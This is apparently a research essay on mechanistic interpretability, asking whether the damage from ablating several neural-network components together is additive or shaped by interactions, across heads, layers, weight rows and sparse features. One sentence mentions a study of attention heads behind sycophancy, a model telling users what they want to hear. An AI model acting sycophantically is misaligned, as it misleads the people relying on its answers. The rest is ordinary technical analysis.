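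Before training, a single head explained less than 5% of another's variance on average. This is close to the 3% expected from the widths alone. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the weights random, a head of width $k$ in a stream of width $m$ should explain about $k/m$ of another's variance, which is $128/4096$ in this model. Training raises the figure partly by making the heads' key matrices overlap. In OLMo-2 7B, the overlap within layers grew steadily for keys and more slowly for queries, while value matrices stayed nearly perpendicular.

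Two heads can have similar activations even if their weights don't overlap. Suppose one head reads the first dimension of the residual stream and another reads the second. Their weights are perpendicular, but if the two dimensions have a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary text, what one head reads predicts what the other reads with an $R^2$ of 0.81. The pair would be dissimilar when measured by weights and similar when measured by activations.

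Heads that can be predicted from each other are also not backups for each other. Researchers fitted the linear map that turns one head's keys into another's, and the network contains no such map to use when a head is ablated. Keys determine only which positions a head attends to, so two heads with similar keys can still carry different information. Even with the fitted maps, replacing half of the stored keys and values with predictions lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.5 percentage points in Falcon3-10B, 5.5 in Qwen3-32B and 9.9 in Llama-3.1 8B. Predicting values did more harm than predicting keys.

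Measures from information theory have the same limitation, which their names make easy to miss. Two variables are redundant if each supplies the same information about a third, and synergistic if some information about the third is available only from both together. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the length of each head's output vector while models generated 100 tokens, then calculated the synergy and redundancy of each pair of heads over time. Length doesn't capture direction, so these measurements can't distinguish two heads that write opposite vectors from two that write identical ones.

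They averaged these values over all of a head's pairs and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. The synergistic heads were mostly in the middle layers. Ablating heads in this order changed the models' output more than ablating them in random order, and adding noise to the most synergistic quarter lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to the most redundant quarter or to random heads. The ranking therefore predicts which heads matter, but averaging removes the information about individual pairs, so these experiments don't test which pairs interact. The random heads could come from any layer, so the result may partly show that middle layers matter more. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also averages similar scores this way before ablating.

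*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) goes further by calling the dependence an interaction. It uses the Harsanyi dividend, which has the same form as the Möbius expansion. But its approximation makes the dividend for a pair equal to their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. All the pairs it reports in the first layers of GPT-2 and BERT have positive values, as expected, since mutual information can't be negative. A positive value therefore doesn't show whether ablating two heads together would do more or less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone.

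### The missing comparison

All three kinds of similarity have had some predictive success, but they have rarely predicted interactions. In image classifiers, clustering neurons by either weights or activations finds some unusually important groups. In language models, similarity between layers' activations usually shows which layers can be removed with little harm to performance, though Amber is a clear exception. Activation similarity came closest to predicting interactions in Gong and colleagues' search for backup name movers. Similarity of downstream effects is the most promising of the three in principle, because it can include the curvature that determines $I$, but Lange and colleagues compared it only with other similarity measures.

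No study of current language models has measured $I$, including its sign, for many pairs of heads and compared it with all three kinds of similarity on held-out heads. Existing pairwise ablations cover small, hand-picked sets. For example, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated pairs of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It found three heads that can substitute for one another, two of them in the same layer.

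Pairs within a layer would be the cleanest place to start, since they can't communicate and any relationship between similarity and $I$ must come from something other than communication. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 15,872 such pairs. Gong and colleagues' timings imply that ablating them all would take about 47 minutes on one graphics card. The heads share key and value matrices in groups of four, so 1,536 of the pairs have identical keys and values and can be compared with the rest.

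## How much of a joint ablation additive and pairwise models predict

Predicting interactions is only worthwhile if they account for a substantial part of the damage from joint ablations. Researchers can measure this by extending the COAR test. They fit an additive model and a pairwise model, which adds a coefficient for each pair of components, to the same joint ablations, then compare the models' errors on held-out ablations.

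The additive and pairwise models both predict the effect of a joint ablation from the effects of other ablations, so a low error doesn't show that the effect could be predicted from the weights. The difference between the two models' errors shows how much pairwise interactions matter. The pairwise model's remaining error comes from interactions among three or more components, noise, or error in the fit.

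### What each model can explain

Suppose an experimenter ablates each component independently with probability $q$. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove a result that splits the variance of the damage by the size of the interaction. In the notation used here, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = q(1-q)\sum_i \bar{D}_i^2 \;+\; q^2(1-q)^2 \sum_{i<j} \bar{I}_{ij}^2 \;+\; \dots$$

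Here $\bar{D}_i$ is the damage from ablating component $i$, and $\bar{I}_{ij}$ is the joint-effect interaction of $i$ and $j$, each averaged over the possible states of the other components. The best additive model explains only the first sum, and the best pairwise model explains the first two. The remaining terms come from triples and larger groups.

An additive model can score well even when components interact strongly. If two components are exact backups for each other, the damage is 1 when both are ablated and 0 otherwise. Suppose each is ablated half the time. Ablating one adds 0 damage if the other is working and 1 if it isn't, so $\bar{D}$ is 0.5 for each. The first sum contributes $0.25 \times (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125$ to the variance and the pair term contributes 0.0625. The additive model therefore explains two thirds of the variance, even though there would be no damage without the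 interaction.

The result also depends on the share of components ablated, and ablating fewer at a time makes a network look more additive. For the same average effects, the weight of a pair term relative to a single term is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share ablated. This is 0.25 if half the components are ablated, but only 0.0475 if 5% are, as in COAR's larger experiments.

### Heads that oppose the name movers

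Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, ran the test on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, using three groups of heads that earlier researchers had identified: the three name movers, their eight backups, and two negative name movers, which suppress names that earlier heads have begun to copy. The score was again the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

Erramilli first mean-ablated whole groups in eight prompt formats. On average, ablating the name movers lowered the score by 0.304, and ablating the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would have raised the score by 1.966, but it raised the score by only 0.136, so $I = +1.830$.

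This interaction is super-additive even though neither group backs up the other. The negative name movers have the most effect when there is a copied name to oppose, so ablating them helps little once the name movers are gone. They behave like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues described. The better-known interaction between the name movers and their backups was smaller, at about 1.08. The interactions ranked in the same order in all eight formats and under zero ablation.

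To test prediction, Erramilli mean-ablated 239 sets of these 13 heads on one prompt format and predicted the effect of each set from a model fitted to other sets. The additive model had a separate curve for each group of heads, so it could capture cases where ablating four backup heads did more than twice the damage of ablating two. Each interaction term added one coefficient, which multiplied the product of the shares ablated in two groups.

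| Model | Mean absolute error (logits) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Plus name movers × backups | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Plus name movers × negative name movers | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Plus backups × negative name movers | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| Plus all three terms | 0.236 | 0.907 |

One term, for the name movers and the heads that oppose them, cut the error by a third. The term for the name movers and their backups barely helped, although ablating both groups completely reveals a large interaction. Erramilli explains that such an interaction adds little if few of the tested sets include nearly all of both groups. Correctly predicting a large $I$ may therefore do little to improve predictions for typical sets.

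Even with the pair terms included, complete group ablations left a three-way interaction of 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation. The test also relied on earlier work to define the groups. Without those groups, a pairwise model of the 13 heads would need 78 pair terms instead of three.

In the larger model Qwen-2.5-7B, pair terms made no detectable difference. Erramilli shifted the residual stream along eight directions, each at a different layer, that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The score compared the probability that the model would start to refuse with the probability that it would start to comply. On 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts, $R^2$ was 0.983 for the additive model and 0.984 for the pairwise model. The confidence interval for the improvement in error ran from −3.6% to +5.7%, so a modest benefit is still possible. The published errors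 imply that the responses had a standard deviation of only about 0.04. If the interventions barely affected the model, we would expect a nearly additive result.

### Two rows of a genomic model

The most extreme pair comes from DNABERT-2, a language model trained on DNA to predict masked parts of a sequence. *Structure is not mechanism* (Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) studies ten rows of the matrices through which the model's MLP layers write to the residual stream, chosen because they produce unusually large activations. Each row determines what one layer writes to one coordinate.

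Ablating row 264 of layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and ablating row 294 of the same layer raised it by 0.0064. Ablating both raised it by 2.0400, about 72 times the sum of the two separate increases, so the interaction is $I = 2.0118$. The rows are in the same layer, so a score that measures communication would miss this pair.

Halving both rows, instead of setting them to zero, produced an interaction of only 0.0528. If the loss had constant curvature, halving both changes would divide their interaction by four, but it fell by a factor of 38. Most of the interaction therefore appears as the rows approach full ablation. Multiplying the half-strength result by four would have predicted about 0.21, a tenth of the true value. A forecast based on curvature near the intact model could fail in the same way.

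Tzanakakis and colleagues then measured 118 larger sets of the ten rows. They fitted four models to 78 of the sets, tuned them on 20 and tested them on the other 20. The table gives the median $R^2$ on the test sets over 100 random divisions of the data.

| Model | Rows halved | Rows ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the measured single damages | −0.21 | −0.45 |
| The same sum, multiplied by one fitted constant | 0.30 | 0.31 |
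| Fitted additive model | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fitted pairwise model | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The negative values mean that adding up the damages from single ablations predicted joint damage less accurately than always guessing the average. Fitting the additive model to joint ablations improved its predictions greatly, as it did for COAR, and adding pair terms improved them further. The pairwise model had a lower mean error than the additive one in all 100 divisions, although these reuse the same 118 sets and so are not independent tests. It predicted better when the rows were halved than when they were fully ablated, even though the largest interaction was far smaller. This is probably because full ablation produces more interactions among three or more rows.

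The largest of the 45 pair terms was for rows 264 and 294. None of the 118 sets consisted of those two rows alone, so the model identified the strongest pair from ablations of other combinations. This forecast is useful, but finding one pair among 45 required about a hundred joint ablations.

Tzanakakis and colleagues also ablated three rows in a single layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of ordinary text. Damage here is the percentage increase in the loss.

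| Rows | Sum of single damages | Joint damage | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | −287.3 |

Ablating row 161 alone raises the loss by 287.2%, but ablating row 749 as well removes almost all of that damage, leaving about as much as ablating row 749 alone. The same pattern pointed to a software error in Rai and Ganguly's jet classifier. Tzanakakis and colleagues checked for this kind of error by repeating the measurements with separately written code and ablating the rows in both orders, and every value stayed the same. They also confirmed that the loss returned to its original value each time they restored the rows.

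The weights may carry information about these signs. Among 19,900 pairs of large rows in the layer, rows 161 and 749 are the most closely aligned (cosine 0.395), and rows 227 and 749 are the most opposed (cosine −0.398). Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers propose no mechanism.

### Removing features and adding them

The effects of sparse autoencoder features are much closer to additive, at least when researchers remove the features. On each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token position. They removed random subsets of these features and recorded the language model's score, using 256 subsets to fit the predictive models and 128 to test them. They repeated this for three language models and six behaviours, including indirect object identification and factual recall.

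The additive model's median unexplained variance ranged from 1.5% to 8.2% across these 18 settings. Adding pair terms raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.978 to 0.996 and improved the ranking in every setting. Adding the same number of random three-way terms worked less well than adding pair terms in all 18, so the gain didn't come simply from having more coefficients.

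The result was very different for steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the stream to change what the model does. Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B with 16 published features, each at a different layer and at its published strength. They measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions under 1,024 combinations of the features, and used half of the combinations to test the predictive models.

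| Model | Share of variance unexplained | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.779 |

Some of the remaining 0.389 is probably fitting error, because the pairwise model has 137 coefficients fitted to only 512 combinations. With ordinary least squares, this would raise the error on new combinations by roughly a third, so a perfectly fitted pairwise model might leave a little under 0.3 unexplained. Interactions among three or more features would still matter far more in steering than in the removal experiments.

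The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Steering added signals that the model had not produced, and it did so at 16 layers instead of one. The experiments also used different scores. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right, so two changes that are each too small to switch an answer can switch it together. This would create an interaction even if the features' effects on the logits were additive.

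### Removing whole layers

When the components are whole layers, researchers can measure many joint ablations directly. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, divided four language models into groups of two adjacent layers. They removed every set of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model, and recorded the rise in loss on ordinary text.

They summarised the results by the interaction share, which is the average gap between the joint damage and the sum of the single damages, divided by the average joint damage:

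| Model | Two groups removed | Largest sets removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (six groups) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% (six groups) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% (six groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (four groups) |

These shares use the plain sum of single damages as the baseline, not a fitted additive model. In DNABERT-2, the plain sum did worse than a fitted additive model, so the shares may overstate what an additive model would miss. Their growth is still informative. A set of two groups contains one pair, while a set of six contains 15 pairs and 20 triples. When three groups were removed, pair terms accounted for 52% to 76% of the departure from additivity.

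The sign of the pair terms depends on how important the layers are. Three to five groups in each model are critical, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubles the perplexity. Pairs of critical groups have large negative terms because the loss saturates once the model has failed.

Pairs of non-critical groups are super-additive on average, and their interaction shrinks as the distance between their layers grows. Su and colleagues fitted an exponential curve with a decay length of 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 in Llama. Six more layers between two groups reduce their expected interaction to about 13% of its original size in Gemma and 39% in Llama. Beyond about ten layers, the interaction is close to zero. Layer distance takes no computation, so any more elaborate forecast of interactions between layers should have to beat it.

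Su and colleagues also tested several explanations for this local effect. The effect persisted when they replaced the groups with their mean output instead of removing them. Self-repair, in which later layers restore the missing output, does not seem to explain it either. The extent of this repair had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the pair terms, compared with 0.72 for distance.

Among pairs at the same distance, groups that add similar things to the residual stream interacted more in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama (partial rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.36), but there was no reliable relationship in Qwen3-14B (0.11) or Gemma (−0.06). Kim and Lim found that more similar layers interacted less, but they used an unsigned measure of interaction and did not hold distance fixed.

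These experiments also show how a pairwise model can fail badly on sets larger than the pairs used to build it. Suppose that removing any one critical group raises the loss by 8, and removing any two raises it by 9, because the loss is near its ceiling. Each pair then has $I = -7$. For four critical groups, the pairwise model adds four single damages of 8 and six pair terms of −7, and predicts

$$4 \times 8 - 6 \times 7 = -10.$$

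A pairwise model would therefore predict that removing all four groups improves the network, when it would actually destroy it. In the real networks, the sets that a pairwise model ranked as safest to remove were between 189 and 226,000 times worse than the best sets. The error arises because a pairwise model extrapolates as if saturation never ended, and adding terms for three or more groups would correct it.

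### Searching for a few large interactions

A pairwise model takes more ablations to fit as the number of components grows. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, it would have 10,440 coefficients, and ordinary least squares would need at least that many ablations. But if only a few interactions are large, researchers can find them with far fewer ablations.

Erramilli tested this on an artificial system with 64 components, in which only four of the 2,080 possible single and pair terms were nonzero. Orthogonal matching pursuit starts with an empty model, then repeatedly adds the term that best matches the remaining error and refits all the terms chosen so far. With 64 to 72 measurements, each changing many components at once, it found the interacting pairs and predicted new combinations with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95. Measuring each pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements.

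This is an easy case because the system contained exactly four terms and the researcher knew the right components. If two components happen to be ablated together in every fitted set, either one explains the results equally well, so the wrong one may be chosen. Erramilli planted a false component of this kind, which was identified using new sets that ablated only one of the two.

ProxySPEX (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) searches real language models for interactions of any size, including pairs, without listing every possible pair. It ablates random sets of components and trains a collection of decision trees to predict the score. Each tree makes a short series of splits based on which components are present, so it can only contain interactions among components on the same branch. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into a sum of interaction terms, keeps the largest terms and refits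 them.

The search relies on large interactions occurring alongside smaller effects of the same components. A tree adds its splits one at a time, so it may never split on a component that seems irrelevant by itself. Backups meet this condition if the experimenter ablates enough components at once. Ablating only 5% of components at a time cuts the average effect of an exact backup from 0.5 to 0.05, so the search could miss it.

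### What explains the differences

The size of the intervention matters in most of these experiments. Halving the rows in DNABERT-2 nearly removed the largest interaction. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the additive model left less variance unexplained in eight of the nine settings they tested. Good additive predictions for mild interventions are therefore weak evidence that the additive model will predict complete ablations well.

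The additive model's accuracy also depends on how much computation follows the intervention. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the additive model of feature removal left about 30% of the variance unexplained at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10, where fewer layers remain in which the features could interact. On the same task in Llama-3.1 8B, however, the unexplained share rose with depth.

How well an additive model predicts a joint ablation can depend on the choice of components, even when the network and the intervention site stay the same. Ma and colleagues replaced each set of 16 feature contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same subspace. The mixtures were less additive than the original features in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the share left unexplained by the additive model rose from 2.2% to 12.0%, although for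 one other task it barely changed.

Erramilli gives a cleaner example, using a small transformer compiled from a program that detects the letter A followed by B. The network's computation stays the same, but how well an additive model fits depends on which components are included. If they include the finished detector, an additive model predicts the output perfectly. If they include only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive model explains about half of the variance in the detector, and adding the product of the two makes the fit perfect.

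The interaction share also depends on what replaces the removed components. Su and colleagues filled each gap left by removed layers with a linear map fitted to imitate those layers. For the largest sets, this cut the interaction share by about half in Llama and a fifth in Gemma, because one map can approximate the combined effect of several neighbouring layers.

Some of the most striking numbers probably reflect how researchers chose the components. The rows in DNABERT-2 had extreme activations, and the heads in GPT-2 small came from a circuit already known to contain backup heads, so neither result estimates how strongly two randomly chosen components interact. Su and colleagues come closest because they removed every combination of layers up to a given size, but layers are very large components. No comparably exhaustive study exists for the heads or neurons of a current model.

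## What a failed forecast says about decomposability

A failed forecast of interactions is rarely enough to conclude that no part-by-part description of the network exists. Every forecast depends on a choice of components, a kind of ablation and a set of features, and any of these may have caused the failure. The conclusion also depends on the definition of "decomposable", since some definitions are much stricter than others.

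### Simon's near-decomposability

In 1962, Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, loosely defined a system as nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other. Each group then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it responds to them only through an aggregate, such as their average.

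Simon's example was heat in a building. Suppose two rooms contain two cubicles each. Cubicles in the same room exchange heat through a thin partition at a rate of 1 per hour, and each cubicle exchanges heat with one in the other room, through a thick wall, at 0.01 per hour. A temperature difference within a room then halves about every 20 minutes, while a difference between the rooms' averages takes about 35 hours to halve. You can therefore ignore the other room when predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next hour, and all you need to know about it for the next week is its average temperature.

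A transformer runs through its layers once, so it has no long run in this sense, but the idea of groups that affect each other through aggregates still applies. Erramilli's model of the indirect-object circuit described each group of heads only by its missing share, and still explained 91% of the variance in joint damage.

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree. Whether the interactions between groups are weak enough to ignore depends on how accurate the description has to be.

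### Components that add up to the weights

Parameter decomposition has stricter conditions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and split it into components of the same length:

$$\theta = \sum_c \theta_c.$$

They want the components to be faithful, meaning that the components add up to the original weights. They also want any one input to require as few components as possible, and each component to be as simple as possible. Without the last condition, the whole network could count as a single component. Faithfulness to the weights is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, which checks only the circuit's behaviour, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.

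In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added a fourth condition, that every subset of components containing the needed ones must be sufficient to produce the output. Let $N$ be the set of components that the network doesn't need on some input, and let $D(S)$ measure how far the output moves when the components in $S$ are ablated. The fourth condition requires $D(S) = 0$ for every subset $S$ of $N$, whereas a weaker condition would require only $D(N) = 0$, so that ablating all of $N$ at once changes nothing. By the Möbius expansion, the fourth condition implies that the individual effect of each component in $N$ and every interaction within $N$ are zero.

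For example, suppose two components write opposite vectors that cancel. Ablating both leaves the output unchanged, but ablating either one changes it by $d$, so the pair has $I = -2d$. The weaker condition would allow a researcher to call both components unneeded, while under the stricter one both count as needed.

A set of 100 unneeded components has about $10^{30}$ subsets, far too many to test. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train a small network to give each component an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token position. The component's strength can then take any value between $g$ and 1. They choose some combinations of strengths at random and use an optimiser to search for the combination that changes the output most. This test is much harder to pass than random ablation because it searches for interactions among the supposedly unneeded components, though it can still miss some.

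The fourth condition does not restrict interactions that involve the needed components. If two heads back each other up exactly, a researcher can satisfy the condition by labelling either head needed and the other unneeded, even though the pair still has $I = +1$. A decomposition can therefore meet the condition even when an additive forecast of joint ablations fails.

Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms fully on every input. If it did, they say, it would have no separable parts to find. They acknowledge that it is partly a philosophical question whether real networks contain "true" mechanisms.

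### Do the components have to add up?

The assumption that mechanisms add up to the weights is called weight linearity, and it can fail in very small examples. Take the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that the network uses its two dimensions to represent three features, along unit vectors $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ at 120° to one another. An obvious decomposition would have one component per feature, $5\,v_i v_i^\top$, which multiplies its own feature by 5. But these three components add up to $7.5$ times the identity matrix instead of 5 times. Shrinking each by a third makes the sum correct, but a component on its own then multiplies its feature by only 3.33. The rest comes from the other two components.

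No edit to the matrix can remove one feature without changing the others. Any two of the vectors span the whole plane, so a matrix that multiplies both by 5 must also multiply the third by 5. It therefore makes sense to treat $M$ as a single component that multiplies every input by 5.

Researchers differ over how much faithfulness to require. A weaker requirement than linearity is that any set of mechanisms can be removed by changing the original network's weights. If the mechanisms are A, B and C, there must be weights $\theta_{AB}$ that give the network without C. Linearity also requires that $\theta_{AB} = \theta_{ABC} - \theta_C$. Transcoders don't guarantee even the weaker property, because removing one of their features may not correspond to any change in the original layer's weights. An interaction between two transcoder features could therefore be a property of the transcoder and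 not of the original network.

In the simplest toy model that Braun and colleagues used, each feature has its own column of the weight matrix, so linearity holds automatically. It is less clear whether linearity holds when many mechanisms share a neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where one mechanism supplies $a$ and another supplies $b$. The neuron fires for any positive $a$ when $b$ is 1, but only for $a$ above 1 when $b$ is missing, so each mechanism's effect on the neuron depends on the other.

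The same neuron shows why linearity in the weights doesn't imply additive effects. The weights on $a$ and $b$ can belong to separate components that add up exactly. But if both inputs are 1, removing either component or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so $I = -1$.

### Size and predictability

A failed forecast is easy to misread as a sign that the interactions are large. Size and predictability are separate quantities. Let $s$ be the share of the variance in joint damage that comes from interactions, and let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in those interactions that a forecast explains on held-out components. If the single effects are known and uncorrelated with the interactions, then a description that uses the single effects and the forecast leaves a share of about

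$$s\,(1 - R^2)$$

of the damage unexplained. Here are four hypothetical networks:

| Interactions | $s$ | $R^2$ | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, predictable | 0.50 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Large, unpredictable | 0.50 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Small, predictable | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Small, unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1.8% |

In the first network, half of the variance comes from interactions, but a description by parts still works because it can include the rule that predicts them. But the rule needs to be short. A list of all 10,296 pairwise interactions between the heads of GPT-2 small would reproduce those interactions exactly without explaining them. A large neural network that predicted interactions accurately would be useful for choosing ablations, but people couldn't read it as a description.

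Of the four networks, only the second is serious evidence against a description by parts, though the problem there could be the choice of components or features. In the third network, the forecast succeeds but adds little, because an additive description was already accurate to within 2%.

The forecast fails in the fourth network, but this hardly matters because the interactions are small. The $R^2$ is 0.1, compared with 0.9 in the first network, yet the description of the fourth network leaves less unexplained. Researchers should therefore report the size of the interactions as well as how accurately they were predicted.

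Small interactions can still add up when many components are ablated together. Suppose ablating any one of 144 heads alone does 0.01 of damage, and every pair has an interaction of $+0.0001$. The single damages add up to 1.44 and the interactions to 1.03. If the interactions instead varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.0001, their total would typically be only about 0.01. Whether small interactions can be ignored depends on whether they share a sign and on how many components the researcher plans to ablate.

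### Finding out why a forecast failed

If the interactions are large and the forecast fails, there are at least six possible explanations. Each has a test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The measurements are noisy | Measure the same interactions on new prompts | The two sets of results disagree |
| The features lack the necessary information | Compare pairs with nearly identical features | Their interactions differ by more than the noise |
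| The components are badly chosen | Merge or split them, keeping the network and prompts fixed | Interactions between the new components are smaller |
| The ablation is unnatural | Use a partial ablation, or outputs from similar inputs | Interactions shrink or become easier to predict |
| Three or more components interact | Measure a pair again with a third component ablated | The pair's interaction changes |
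| The dependence is irreducible | Try all of the above, with many different groupings | Nothing helps |

Noise should come first, because the other tests all need reliable measurements, and a forecast can't be expected to exceed the noise ceiling.

The test for missing information also distinguishes bad features from a bad predictor. If two pairs have identical features but interactions of 0.1 and 0.9, any forecast that uses only those features must be wrong by at least 0.4 on one of them, and more training data won't help. If pairs with similar features consistently have similar interactions, the features contain the information and the predictor has failed to use it. Ahmad and colleagues' alignment score is an example of a bad feature because it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

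For the test of higher-order terms, compare a pair's interaction in the intact network with its interaction when C is already missing. The second quantity is

$$D(ABC) - D(AC) - D(BC) + D(C) = I(AB) + I(ABC),$$

so the difference between the two is exactly the triple term. A single triple takes one new joint ablation if its pairs have already been measured, but a network has too many triples to check them all. The errors left by a fitted pairwise model can show whether such terms matter overall.

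The same failure can have more than one explanation. For example, when Xu's cluster of co-active heads failed its closure test in OLMoE, co-activation may have lacked the necessary information, zero ablation may have disturbed the model in unusual ways, or single heads may have been the wrong units.

One experiment can't establish irreducible dependence, because there are so many alternative groupings. Ten components can be grouped in 115,975 ways. One clear theoretical example of irreducible dependence is a network of ten components whose score is 1 when an even number of them are missing and 0 when an odd number are. Removing any one component does damage of 1, each pair has an interaction of −2, each triple has one of +4, and the terms keep doubling in size and alternating in sign until the one for all ten reaches −512. A pairwise forecast would be useless. Merging the components into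 five pairs and ablating only whole pairs would make every interaction vanish, but only because these ablations never change the score.

But this network also has a very short description, which is that its score depends on whether the number of missing components is even. It has no description in which each part has its own effect. The hardest network to describe would have a random score for each of the 1,024 combinations, because its shortest full description would be the list of scores.

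### Merging two backup heads

The simplest case in which badly chosen components interact strongly is one mechanism split between two heads. Suppose heads A and B are exact backups with $I(A,B) = +1$. A third head, C, does unrelated work, and removing it causes damage of 0.3 whether or not A and B are present.

Now treat A and B as one unit, $U$, that researchers ablate as a whole. Ablating $U$ does damage of 1, ablating C does 0.3, and ablating both does 1.3, so

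$$I(U, C) = 1.3 - 1 - 0.3 = 0.$$

The network hasn't changed, but three components that interacted strongly have become two whose effects add. A forecast that failed on the original heads because it could not detect backups would no longer need to detect them.

Merging does not always work so well. In general,

$$I(U, C) = I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C).$$

Merging components into one unit removes the interactions among them but keeps the sum of their interactions with components outside the unit. It therefore helps only if the strong interactions are inside the units, which is the condition for near-decomposability. In the indirect-object circuit, merging the three name movers with their eight backups would remove the interaction between those two groups. Removing the larger interaction that Erramilli found between the name movers and the heads that oppose them would require a bigger unit.

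Merging also loses detail. A description of what happens when $U$ is present or absent can't predict the effect of ablating A alone, but researchers can retain that ability by describing the interior of each unit separately. Suppose the 144 heads of GPT-2 small formed 36 nearly separate units of four heads each. Researchers would then have to study 630 pairs of units and 216 pairs of heads inside them, instead of all 10,296 pairs of heads. Merging everything produces a single unit with no interactions and no explanation, so researchers need a penalty for large units, like the simplicity condition in parameter decomposition. They should also test the units on prompts that weren't used to choose them, because a search over many groupings will find some that look separate by chance.

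Sometimes the right change is to split a component or to define a new one from parts of several. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces they split attention layers into typically span more than one head. If a mechanism occupies parts of three heads, merging those heads would also include whatever else they do.

### Three neurons in a simulated fly

One network is, in effect, small enough that every interaction in a circuit can be calculated. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) studies a 4,604-neuron simulation of the fly's nerve cord, built from a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Stimulating one of the neurons makes the motor neurons oscillate in a rhythm associated with walking, and damage here means the loss of that rhythm.

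Other researchers had already reduced the simulation to 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Only the three interneurons could be removed without removing the input or the output, so Mahdavi and colleagues could calculate all three pairwise interactions and the triple term. The interaction between 277 and 617 was −0.89. The other two pairwise interactions were between about −0.06 and −0.10, and the triple term was +0.058. Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that the circuit is close to pairwise-decomposable, with one dominant pair.

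This conclusion depends on which neurons are present at the start. The same paper reports what happens when the neurons are removed from the 148-neuron circuit, averaged over 32 random settings of the simulation's parameters. The intact circuit has damage of 0.017 relative to the full simulation. Removing any one of the three interneurons raises this to 0.912, and removing two or all three also gives 0.912. Each removal therefore adds damage of 0.895, however many neurons it includes, and the interactions follow directly:

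| Term | Published value | Starting from the 148-neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 277 and 617 | −0.89 | −0.895 |
| Each pair with 1167 | −0.06 to −0.10 | −0.895 |
| All three | +0.058 | +0.895 |

The published values look as if they came from an experiment on the full network of 4,604 neurons, where neuron 86 can largely replace neuron 1167. When Mahdavi and colleagues replaced 1167 with 86 in the small circuit, the damage was only 0.078. If removing 1167 from the full network does a small amount of damage $x$, and removing either 277 or 617 destroys the rhythm completely, then the pairs that include 1167 should have interactions of $-x$ and the triple term should be $+x$. The published values are close to this pattern.

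A pairwise model would therefore succeed from one starting point and fail from the other. In the small circuit, it predicts that removing all three neurons causes $3 \times 0.895 - 3 \times 0.895 = 0$ damage, but the rhythm disappears. The small circuit is still easy to describe. Its interactions are large and include a triple term, but they follow from the short rule that the rhythm requires all three neurons.

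Mahdavi and colleagues compute their non-decomposability index from positive interactions only, so it detects neurons that back each other up but not neurons that depend on each other. The index is therefore zero for the small circuit, where all the pairs have negative interactions, even though removing one neuron does as much damage as removing three.

The pairwise values also need checking. The paper reports that an earlier version of the code had a sign error and that the sizes of the interactions haven't been validated, and it recommends reproducing them independently. It also reports tests of 24 random pairs elsewhere in the network, all of which had an interaction of exactly zero. A forecast of zero for all 10.6 million pairs in the network would probably be right almost everywhere but miss the pair that matters most, so an average over all pairs is a poor measure of how decomposable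 this network is.

### Neurons with one main job

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, that a network's own neurons are mostly good units of explanation. If he is right, forecasts may fail because of badly chosen components less often than many researchers have assumed.

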